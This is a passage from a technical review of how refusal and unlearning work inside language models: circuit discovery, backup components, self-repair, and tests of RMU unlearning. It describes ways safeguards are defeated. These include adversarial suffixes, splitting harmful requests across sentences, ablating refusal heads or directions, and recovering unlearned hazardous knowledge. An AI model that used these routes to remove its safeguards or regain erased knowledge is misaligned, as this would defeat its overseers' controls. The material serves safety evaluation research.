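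They then swapped the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral prompts. Let H be the refusal heads' contribution on the harmful prompt and N their contribution on the neutral one, with H′ and N′ the values after the swap. The results are shares of the original gap:

forward = (H − H′) / (H − N)

backward = (N′ − N) / (H − N)

If H is 10 and N is 2, Qwen2.5's results mean that the value would fall from 10 to about 7.5 on the harmful prompt and rise from 2 to about 6.1 on the neutral one. The table also shows how often the intact models responded safely to harmful requests, with and without a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusal.

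| Model | Forward | Backward | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% | 100% | 27% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% | 64% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% | 100% | 55% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% | 100% | 53% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% | 100% | 72% |

Chu and colleagues present the swap as a way to rule out a shared upstream cause. Zeroing the heads had arguably done that already, since an upstream cause can't explain a change the researchers made. The swap is still the better experiment because it uses values the model produces in normal operation and tests the connection in both directions. The effect is clear both ways in five of the six models.

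Even in those five, 65 to 81% of the gap remained after the harmful prompt lost its detection signal, so most of the difference could reach the refusal heads by other paths. The backward share is larger in every model, which suggests that the detection heads' signal overlaps with others, much as refusal and vague wording did in the mediation example. According to the paper, all other computation stayed fixed during the swap. If that includes the MLP neurons between the two groups of heads, the percentages leave out anything those neurons relay.

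The strength of this connection is a poor predictor of how often a model responds safely. LLaMA-3 has almost no forward effect, yet it responded safely to every plain request and resisted the adversarial suffix better than the other five models. Guanaco has a clear effect in both directions but responded unsafely to 36% of plain requests. Doubling the output of LLaMA-3's detection heads raised its safe responses under the adversarial suffix from 72% to 97%, so those heads can affect safety in that model even though the swap had little effect.

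The prompts also limit the result to requests in which one word reveals the harm. A user can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking sentences, and detection heads chosen because they attend to a single word may play no part in refusing it. The experiment scored the swap by the refusal heads' contribution, so it doesn't give a harm rate even for the single-word route.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) points to a path that a test ending at the refusal heads could miss. In six Qwen reasoning models, information about harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote strong refusal signals mainly at the start of the answer. A model could therefore recognise harm long before anything turned that recognition into a refusal.

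### Whether importance scores find the right units

Researchers usually rank components by some score and test only the top of the list. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such rankings pick out units that affect behaviour. The units were *neuron rows*, each the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. Three of the seven rankings used attribution, which works backwards from the output to estimate each row's contribution. The other four ranked rows by weight size, by activation size, by a combination of the two, and at random.

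For refusal, they searched for rows that favour compliance, set them to zero and checked whether the model refused more often. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 48.8% of hate prompts. After they removed the rows chosen by attribution, it refused 82 to 95% of hate and crime prompts and at most 8% of matched harmless ones. When they instead removed the rows with the highest average activation, refusals of hate prompts fell to 12.4%.

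In the general language test, activation rankings computed from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, but the ranking was still a bad guide to which rows the model depended on. Agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't prove that a score identifies the right units.

Eswar and colleagues also used a stricter control than Chu and colleagues did. Zeroing random rows, with the number in each layer matched, gave 26% refusal on crime prompts, compared with 93% for the rows chosen by attribution. The effect therefore depended on which rows were zeroed, not just on their depth. The edits also raised over-refusal on one benchmark from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points.

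Attribution finds rows that affect refusal, but not the only ones. Two attribution methods shared just 3 to 6% of their top rows, yet removing either method's rows produced refusal. Eswar and colleagues deliberately do not claim that refusal needs any of these rows. Because they removed rows that favour compliance, the experiment also doesn't show which rows generate refusal in the intact model.

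The rankings depended on the harm category. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap (rows on both lists divided by rows on either list) was 0.445 between hate and crime prompts and 0.287 between medical and legal prompts. Between either of the first two categories and either of the last two, it was at most 0.13. A shortlist made from hate prompts could therefore leave out most of the rows relevant to medical prompts.

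### Too many paths to test

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, joined by 32,491 edges if each head's three inputs count separately. Testing every edge is feasible. But in each of its 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or bypass them, and then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and

26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

paths in total. At a million tests per second, a complete check would take about 3,000 years. For Llama-3, counting heads in this way raises the earlier figure of 3³² paths to 66³², or more than 10⁵⁸.

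Even edge-by-edge searches take a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and discards each edge whose ablation changes the result by less than a set threshold. Extracting the circuits took about 736 GPU-hours for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

*Attribution patching* is much cheaper because it replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an activation *a*, a replacement *ã* and an output measure M, the predicted effect is

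(ã − a) × ∂M/∂a

As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for this method. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from *a* to *ã*. Suppose the probability of refusal follows the usual S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the ablation moves *a* from 5 to −5. The probability falls by about 99 percentage points. The estimated fall is only 7 points because the curve is nearly flat at *a* = 5, and the error is largest where the model is most likely to refuse.

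A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. In Makou and colleagues' larger models, the circuits it found recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. However, a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on a public benchmark of circuit discovery, so this gap doesn't hold in general.

Many studies combine gradient estimates with exact patching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* first patched whole layers to choose the important ones, then used gradient estimates to shortlist five attention heads, and finally ran exact patching on those heads and the MLPs. The final measurements are reliable for the components tested, but any head that the estimates wrongly ranked low was never tested exactly.

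Averaging over prompts hides rare routes here too. If cutting an edge raises harm by 50 points, but only on a route that accounts for 2% of the prompts, its average effect is 1 point. It then ranks below an edge whose removal raises harm by 3 points on every prompt. The search would have to rank edges separately for each route to avoid this.

Testing edges individually can also miss joint effects. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of three edges in GPT-2 on the same name-completion task. Cutting any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. One cut already breaks the chain, so the drop after a second cut must involve other paths that share the chain's edges. A search of single edges would have discarded all three, and testing every pair in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million experiments.

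### Different searches, different circuits

The shortcuts are more worrying because they don't all lead to the same circuit. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the name task that each reached 100% accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their edges. They also showed that ACDC's result depends on the order in which it visits the heads in a layer, even though that order has no significance for the task.

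Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, systematically varied the search settings, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is located in early layers (41% of circuits), followed by late layers (28%). Differences in circuit size explain much of the disagreement, but 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still led to different conclusions.

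Researchers disagree on whether such circuits are different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band helped almost as much on the other bands, so they concluded that the circuits implement the same computation. But Mahale found that the examples two circuits got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Circuit quality may explain part of the difference, because Makou and colleagues held their method fixed, while many of Mahale's smallest circuits did little better than guessing. It can't explain all of it, because agreement stayed near chance even among Mahale's largest and most accurate circuits.

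*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a more stable method, which includes a component only if it is selected consistently under random deletions. Repeated runs on image models had an average overlap of 0.97. The method addresses noise in the search, but a stable result can still be wrong, as the reproducible activation ranking in Eswar and colleagues' audit shows.

Prompt wording is harder to deal with. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for differently phrased versions of the same task. On a grammar task, the circuits for two groups of templates barely overlapped. Nobody can list every possible phrasing, so Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete circuit for a task is attainable. They didn't study refusal, but if it behaves similarly, a path traced with requests phrased as "Explain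 how to make" may not be the one that produces the refusal when the same request appears in a story or a translation exercise.

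## When removing a part changes nothing

The searches in the previous section remove one component or connection at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. They fail when the model has a spare. Suppose a refusal mechanism has two parts, A and B, and either one is enough to make the model refuse. On one route the harm rate is 2% with both parts in place, and it stays at 2% if a researcher removes A alone or B alone. Removing both raises it to 90%. In another mechanism, B triggers refusal only when it receives a signal from A, so losing either part raises the harm rate to 90%. (All these numbers are invented.)

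| Removed | Harm rate if either part is enough | Harm rate if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| A | 2% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 90% |
| A and B | 90% | 90% |

A whole-mechanism ablation compares the top and bottom rows and finds an effect of 88 points in both cases. If either part is enough, removing A or B alone has no effect, and a researcher who discards every part with zero effect will discard the whole mechanism. If the model needs both parts, removing either one has an effect of 88 points, and adding these effects gives 176 points of protection, twice the actual amount.

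The *interaction* between the parts measures this mismatch. With D for the rise in the harm rate after a removal,

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

which is 88 points if either part is enough and −88 if the model needs both. A positive interaction means the parts can stand in for each other.

In practice, backup parts are usually imperfect. Suppose the harm rate is 90% with neither A nor B, and each part independently stops 90% of otherwise harmful attempts. The rate is then 9% with one part and 0.9% with both. Removing one part raises the rate by only 8.1 points, while removing both raises it by 89.1. The smaller increase can still matter, because if the limit is 5%, losing either part puts the route's harm rate above it.

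A part may also have a backup on some pathways but not on others. If parts A and B both recognise malware requests in English but only A recognises them in Swahili, removing both raises harm equally in the two languages, while removing A alone raises it only in Swahili. An evaluator has to remove parts one at a time and score each language separately to learn that A has no backup in Swahili.

### The name-completion circuit

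The best-documented backups in a language model are in the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small from the previous section, where the model has to choose "Ana" over the repeated name "Ben". Researchers call the task *indirect object identification* because the missing name is the indirect object of the verb. The circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Ben" occurs twice, and others use this to shift later heads' attention away from "Ben". *Name movers* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one.

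Three name movers seemed to do most of the copying. When the circuit's discoverers removed all three at once, they were surprised that the margin fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the damaged model and used the term *backup name movers* for the eight heads that now contributed most to the right name. Four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers even in the intact model. The others were more varied, and one mostly copied the wrong name until the three main heads were removed.

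In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same circuit on their own prompts. Removing the three main heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

The MLPs gave a similar result in the original study. GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all eleven later MLPs. This doesn't prove that the MLPs compensate for each other, since eleven small drops in performance can add up to a large one.

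### Completeness

The backups expose a weakness in the faithfulness score. A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still contain only one of two interchangeable halves. The circuit's discoverers therefore added a criterion called *completeness*. Let F be the average margin, M the full model, C the circuit and K any set of components in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

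is small for every K, where the backslash again means "except those in". In words, the circuit and the model must respond alike when they lose the same parts.

Suppose a model contains two halves, and the margin is 4 whether one or both are present. A researcher who finds only one half will see a margin of 4 in both the circuit and the model. Removing that half from both leaves an empty circuit with a margin of 0, but the model still has a margin of 4 because it contains the half the researcher missed.

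A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million (2²⁶) subsets, so the researchers who found it tested only samples. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the difference as large as possible. The largest difference they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. So the circuit was still missing something, and most of the subsets that revealed this had no obvious interpretation.

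The researchers who found the 26-head circuit also tried a smaller one without backup heads. The smaller circuit's margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. Someone choosing between them by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit that left out the backup heads.

For refusal, the corresponding test is to remove the supposed refusal circuit and check whether refusals stop. The 3,000 selected edges described earlier failed this test, because the model still refused some harmful prompts without them.

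### Searching for backups

An exhaustive completeness test is impractical, but a researcher who knows the main parts can search for their backups directly. Gong and colleagues published a method for this in July 2026. *Conditional co-ablation* measures each candidate's effect in the intact model and again with the main parts removed.

Let z₀ be the intact model's scores for all possible next tokens, and z with a subscript the scores after removing the parts named there. For a candidate *u* and a set of main parts S, the two effects are

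δ(u) = z₀ − z_{u}

δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S and u}

and the candidate's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Here E is the variance of the changes across possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the intact model gave each token and averaged over the prompts. Raising every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the model's predictions, and the variance in that case is zero.

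The subtraction separates backups from parts that always matter. A part with the same effect in both states scores zero, however large that effect is, and so does an irrelevant part. A backup scores high because its effect appears or grows only after the main parts are removed.

#### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of individual components in the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. Their proof uses a small model whose output is

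output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where *q* is 1 while the main part works and 0 after its removal, *b* is 1 while the backup is present and 0 without it, and *w* is the signal that either part can supply.

In the intact model *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *b*, and removing the backup changes nothing. The gradient with respect to *b*, (1 − q) × w, is also zero. A component *n* that has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula also has zero removal effect and zero gradient, so its measurements are identical to the backup's. Once the main part is removed, *q* is 0 and the bracket equals *b*. Removing the backup then deletes the whole signal, while removing *n* still does nothing.

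This is a serious problem for gradient-based shortlists such as those from attribution patching. A fully dormant backup would drop off the list before the exact tests began, and more prompts or more precise gradients wouldn't help. However, the proof covers only scores that use a component's own activation, gradient and removal effect. A score based on which heads tend to be active together did almost as well as conditional co-ablation at recognising the known backups in GPT-2 small.

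#### Interactions with several parts

The change in a candidate's effect is also a sum of interactions:

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R and u)

where R runs over every non-empty subset of S. If S has one member, the sum is just the interaction between two parts from the start of this section. With three main heads it has seven terms: three for pairs, three for groups of three and one for all four heads together. Two measurements per candidate give the total, so the researcher doesn't have to test every combination. The total can still mislead, since a positive term may cancel a negative one.

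#### How well the search works

On the name-completion circuit, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and ranked the other 141. They scored each ranking by the probability that a random known backup head ranks above a random other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, scored 0.758, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

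Because only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a method can score 0.941 and still rank many non-backups near the top of the list. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the list, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

Two further tests support the result. In the first, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as losing the name movers, and the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. In the second, the researchers removed the main heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs to stop those eight from compensating, and the margin fell by a further 0.90.

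The search took six minutes on one GPU for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, so computing time is no obstacle for models of that size. Its main requirement is that somebody has already identified the main parts. The evidence is weaker beyond the known backups. In twelve further tests on this task and a task of continuing repeated text, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured compensation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

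### Explanations of self-repair

*Self-repair* is a change in later components that makes up for an ablation. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the name-completion circuit, suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation in 2023 by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

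*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) tested how a language model completed factual statements, such as which sport a player was known for, when whole layers were removed. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which tended to lower the score of the most likely answer in the intact model, lowered it less when the layer promoting that answer was removed. Together, these responses compensated most for the removal of middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost score.

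McGrath and colleagues used a simple model to show that an unchanged output can have two quite different causes. Let a component pass on the value *x*, which normally equals its input *u*, and let a later component add f:

y = x + f

Under *erasure*, f is always −x. If *u* is 3, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. Under true self-repair, f is 0 while *x* equals *u*, and becomes *u* otherwise, so the output is 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after. Removing the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but under self-repair the later component replaces the first one's contribution, whereas under erasure that contribution never reached the output.

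*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single attention heads and from selected tasks to ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

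They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the effect came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model uses it. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left, even if no other component compensates for the missing head. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

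A few MLP neurons contributed to self-repair because they normally erase part of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds 10 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, so together they add 3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of self-repair. They also warned that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, so some apparent repairs may be side effects of the experiment.

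### Compensation as a standing response

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* for a single explanation after all. They proposed that the components that seem to react to an ablation were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without the signal, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after the ablation from one that responds in proportion to the signal. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the signal in steps.

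The researchers had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the *core*, that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core's activation to different doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between the two.

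For example, if the core's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of λ sets it to

a(λ) = 4 + 2λ

Setting the activation to zero then corresponds to a dose of −2, which goes well past "no signal" and gives the model an exaggerated version of the signal for a false statement. The dose also differs between pairs of statements, so setting every activation to zero applies many different doses that the experimenter didn't choose.

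For each later direction *r* in the model, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the right verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The constant own_r is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ_r is the strength of its response to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the direction contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. An experimenter who compared only the intact model and the dose of −1 would see the direction switch from opposing the right verdict to strongly supporting it, although own_r and γ_r stayed the same.

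Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted lines to the results at three doses and used them to predict the results at doses in between. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some threshold would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. The match supports a steady response but doesn't prove it is exactly linear, since other smooth curves could fit the same points. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off.

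The sample also limits the conclusion. The researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and measured a one-word verdict. Refusing a request and then writing several paragraphs of explanation may not work the same way.

#### Where the two accounts differ

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that the model recruits after a loss. According to Ahmad and colleagues, deletion "releases a gain rather than recruiting one". The measurements show a smaller difference than these descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the loss of the main heads. This contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the main heads. The backups were never fully dormant, so they only approximate the perfectly silent backup in the proof.

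Ahmad and colleagues tested their own account on the same circuit by changing the signal from two of the three main heads. Of the ten later heads that this could affect, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Seven of the ten were backups, and five of those followed the law. The other two backups showed no measurable response, which neither account explains well. The steepest slope, seven times as steep as the next, belonged to a head known for suppressing whatever name the model is about to write. Some of the compensation in this circuit therefore comes from reduced suppression rather than from other heads replacing the missing ones.

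The accounts call for different searches. If backups respond all the time, a small change to the main part should reveal them, and the evaluator doesn't need to remove it. Ahmad and colleagues compared weights to predict roughly which directions would respond most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. If some backups are dormant, the evaluator has to remove the main part to find them. Neither paper tested a safety mechanism, so until someone settles the question for refusal, the safer choice is to measure each candidate with and without the main part, which works in both cases.

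### Redundancy within refusal

The most direct evidence of backups for refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders to look for features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search selected 2,538 features for Gemma and 110 for Llama, but 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the Llama features were inactive on the prompts for which they were selected.

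Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero. The silent features could matter only if removing the active ones switched them on. To test this, the researchers removed only the active features. Llama then answered 372 of 861 harmful prompts, compared with about 600 when they removed both groups. Gemma answered 103, compared with about 280. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

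They also watched the silent features directly, and in the Llama prompts they kept for this analysis, 74% became active once the active set was removed. This is good evidence that testing the active features alone underestimates the joint role of the active and silent features. It's less clear that the silent features represent refusal. Nearly all of those that switched on in Llama did so at the marker that opens every text, and about 31% had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. Rushing and Nanda's warning about unnatural states may apply here. In Gemma, however, turning these features up made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher settings, refuse to discuss it, so at least some of them can influence refusal.

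#### Sparing the main layer

In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher looked for redundancy between layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by computing a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers. Removing the direction at layer 12 had more effect than removing the direction at any other single layer, which made layer 12 look like the main site of refusal. When the researcher removed each layer's own direction at all 32 layers, the model did not refuse 97 of 100 harmful prompts. The count was 98 when the researcher did the same at every layer except layer 12.

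The result shows that the ablation doesn't need to include layer 12. It doesn't support the researcher's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. Even if layer 12 were the only source of the refusal signal, ablating at layer 13 would still delete most of that signal, provided the two layers' directions were similar. A test of redundancy would have to stop layer 12 from writing the signal, leave the later layers alone, and check whether the model still refused.

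#### No single head matters

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model with 28 layers of 12 heads. None of the 336 removals lowered the refusal rate. A result of exactly zero could mean that the code had failed to change anything, so Kwon also checked the model's scores for the next token. These changed by a vector of length about 23, so the ablations had taken effect.

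Removing a head can have little effect even when no other head compensates for the loss. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal and the other components contribute −5, for a total of 5, and the probability of refusal follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section. Removing one head lowers the signal to 4 and the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, which a test with a few dozen prompts would probably miss. Removing all ten lowers the signal to −5 and the probability to 0.7%. Removing one head has little effect because the ten together supply more signal than refusal requires, not because the other nine change their behaviour.

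An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording the strength of the refusal signal as well as the number of refusals. If each head contributes a fixed amount, removing one always lowers the signal by that amount. If other heads compensate, the signal falls by less. Joint removal matters in both cases. In the attention-head experiment described at the start of this report, switching off groups of heads raised harmful output substantially, though in different models from Kwon's.

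*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies attention heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and reports that removing as few as 3% of them brought harmful output below 10%. The paper gives self-repair as one reason why ablation alone may not give the best results. Refusal-suppressing heads can also cause a null result in another way. If a researcher removes one together with a head that promotes refusal, their effects may cancel, and the model refuses as often as before even though no other component has compensated.

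#### Backups on different routes

Most of these experiments pooled their harmful prompts, so they don't show whether a backup for one harm category also works for another. Prakash and colleagues recorded which of five categories activated each Llama feature. Most features were active on dangerous or sensitive topics, often together with other categories. But a feature can be active in a category without causing refusals there. Also, when three people labelled a sample of the features from their descriptions and the text that activated them most, their majority labels matched the recorded categories only 13% of the time. To find out whether a category has a backup, an evaluator would need to remove the main part, then each candidate backup, and count harmful answers in that category after every removal.

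## Checking whether unlearning closed every route

Refusal stops a model from using knowledge it still has, so a request that gets past refusal can draw on that knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. If it succeeded completely, an evaluator would have little need to test routes one by one, because no language or question format could elicit knowledge the model no longer has.

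The usual evidence that unlearning worked is a lower benchmark score. In one informal 2026 test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 73.2% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly before unlearning and 28.0% afterwards. This is a whole-mechanism comparison, with unlearning off in the original model and on in the altered one. The difference of 45.2 points is the pooled effect E over the benchmark's questions.

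Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives about 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

By this estimate, the model had the knowledge to answer 64% of the questions before unlearning and 4% afterwards. Very little of that knowledge seems to remain, at least for English multiple-choice questions.

### Erased and suppressed knowledge

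Unlearning can *erase* knowledge, so that the model no longer contains it, or *suppress* it, so that the model still contains it but something keeps it out of the answers. Suppose unlearning deletes 100 facts from model A. In model B, it leaves the same facts in place but adds a signal that garbles the answer whenever the model recognises the topic in English. Both models score at chance on an English test and have the same E. If an evaluator asks the questions in Swahili, model A still scores at chance, while model B answers correctly.

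Suppressing a fact closes only the routes on which the suppression takes effect. Erasing the fact closes every route that needs the fact itself, although a user may still be able to work it out from other facts the model has kept.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, similarly distinguish *behavioural forgetting*, where a model seems to have forgotten on one test, from *information inaccessibility*, where nobody can recover the information by any of a stated set of methods. They accept that no experiment can certify inaccessibility, but argue that testing more ways of reaching the same information gives better evidence of inaccessibility.

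### Splitting the effect of RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a method from 2024 that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics. It trains the model on two kinds of text and penalises a different quantity for each. On hazardous text the penalty is

‖a′ − c·u‖²

and on ordinary text it is

‖a′ − a‖²

Here *a* is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, *a′* is the activation of the model in training, and the double bars denote vector length. The vector *u* is a fixed random vector of length 1, and *c* is a large constant. Training pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector and keeps activations on other text near their original values. Neither penalty measures whether the model still contains a fact.

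In an informal experiment that year, two researchers examined Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, after RMU training meant to make it unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. When they gave it questions on these topics, its activations changed direction and became much longer at the layer the training had targeted, and the model wrote gibberish. They estimated the added direction for each domain by comparing average activations in the original and unlearned models. They then removed both directions with the same projection that other researchers use to remove refusal. The model mostly wrote coherent text again, though its answers did not always match the original model's.

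The share of the lost score that came back is

(score after removal − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

This was about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. Removing the added directions therefore separated the part of unlearning's effect that depended on them from the part that did not. The split differed by domain, which a pooled score would have hidden. Because the researchers removed both directions together, the experiment doesn't show whether each one affected only its own domain.

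The part that did not come back may not have been erased. A difference between averages only approximates the vector that the model adds, so some of the interference may have remained. The researchers also suggested that training had redirected neurons that used to contribute to the right answers, so that they now wrote junk. The training code changed what these neurons write but not what they respond to. If this explanation is right, the model may have lost a late step in producing the answer and kept earlier ones. The researchers' preliminary checks of this explanation were inconclusive.

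#### A small replication

The 2026 test in which the biology score fell from 73.2% to 28.0% was part of a replication on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. Removing the direction that RMU had added raised the score to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the lost points. The recovery was 61% for a variant of RMU, but only 19% for one of the other methods.

The same researcher also tested whether unlearning works by making the model refuse. In the RMU variant, removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered no biology knowledge. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal and unlearning were therefore separate mechanisms in that model. An evaluator who had removed only refusal would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

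Results from the other five models were inconclusive. Some models produced incoherent text whatever the prompt, and in plain RMU the refusal direction only partly controlled refusal. One model refused no harmful requests even before the ablation, although the original Llama refused 98%. Unlearning had damaged a different safeguard in that model, and a biology benchmark would not reveal the damage.

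A higher score doesn't always mean that knowledge has returned. The researcher read a small sample of answers that had changed from wrong to right, and the reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40% of those from RMU and 47% of those from its variant. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the choice or had no bearing on it. Even for questions that the models had answered correctly throughout, the reasoning supported the answer only 60 to 63% of the time, so the unlearned models were already reasoning badly. In a different test, one unlearned model's biology score rose by 28 points, but its general knowledge score rose by 30, so the intervention had mostly repaired general damage to the model.

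### Restoring one component at a time

An evaluator can also run the ablation in reverse, by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one and checking which of them bring the knowledge back. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using two unlearning methods and ten well-known concepts per model. Their experiment treats the output of an MLP as a weighted sum:

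MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The *value vectors* v are weights that stay the same for every input, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. The *coefficients* m depend on the input and determine how much each vector contributes to the MLP's output. Unlearning could change the vectors, the coefficients, or the attention that carries information to and from the MLPs.

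The researchers restored each of these separately, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and compared the scores for possible next tokens with those of the original model:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave more than 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods change how the model retrieves its knowledge but leave the stored knowledge in place.

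The near-zero result for the value vectors is weaker evidence that they survived than it looks, because the vectors and coefficients multiply each other. Suppose the original model has a coefficient of 4 and a vector entry of 2, which contribute 8. Unlearning reduces the coefficient to 0.1 and the entry to 1.9, which contribute 0.19. Restoring the entry raises the contribution only to 0.2. The result would also be 0.2 if unlearning had reduced the entry to zero, so this test can't distinguish an intact vector from an erased one. Restoring the coefficient can, since it gives 7.6 with the nearly intact entry and 0 with the erased one. The recovery of 0.8 from restoring the coefficients is therefore better evidence that the vectors survived.

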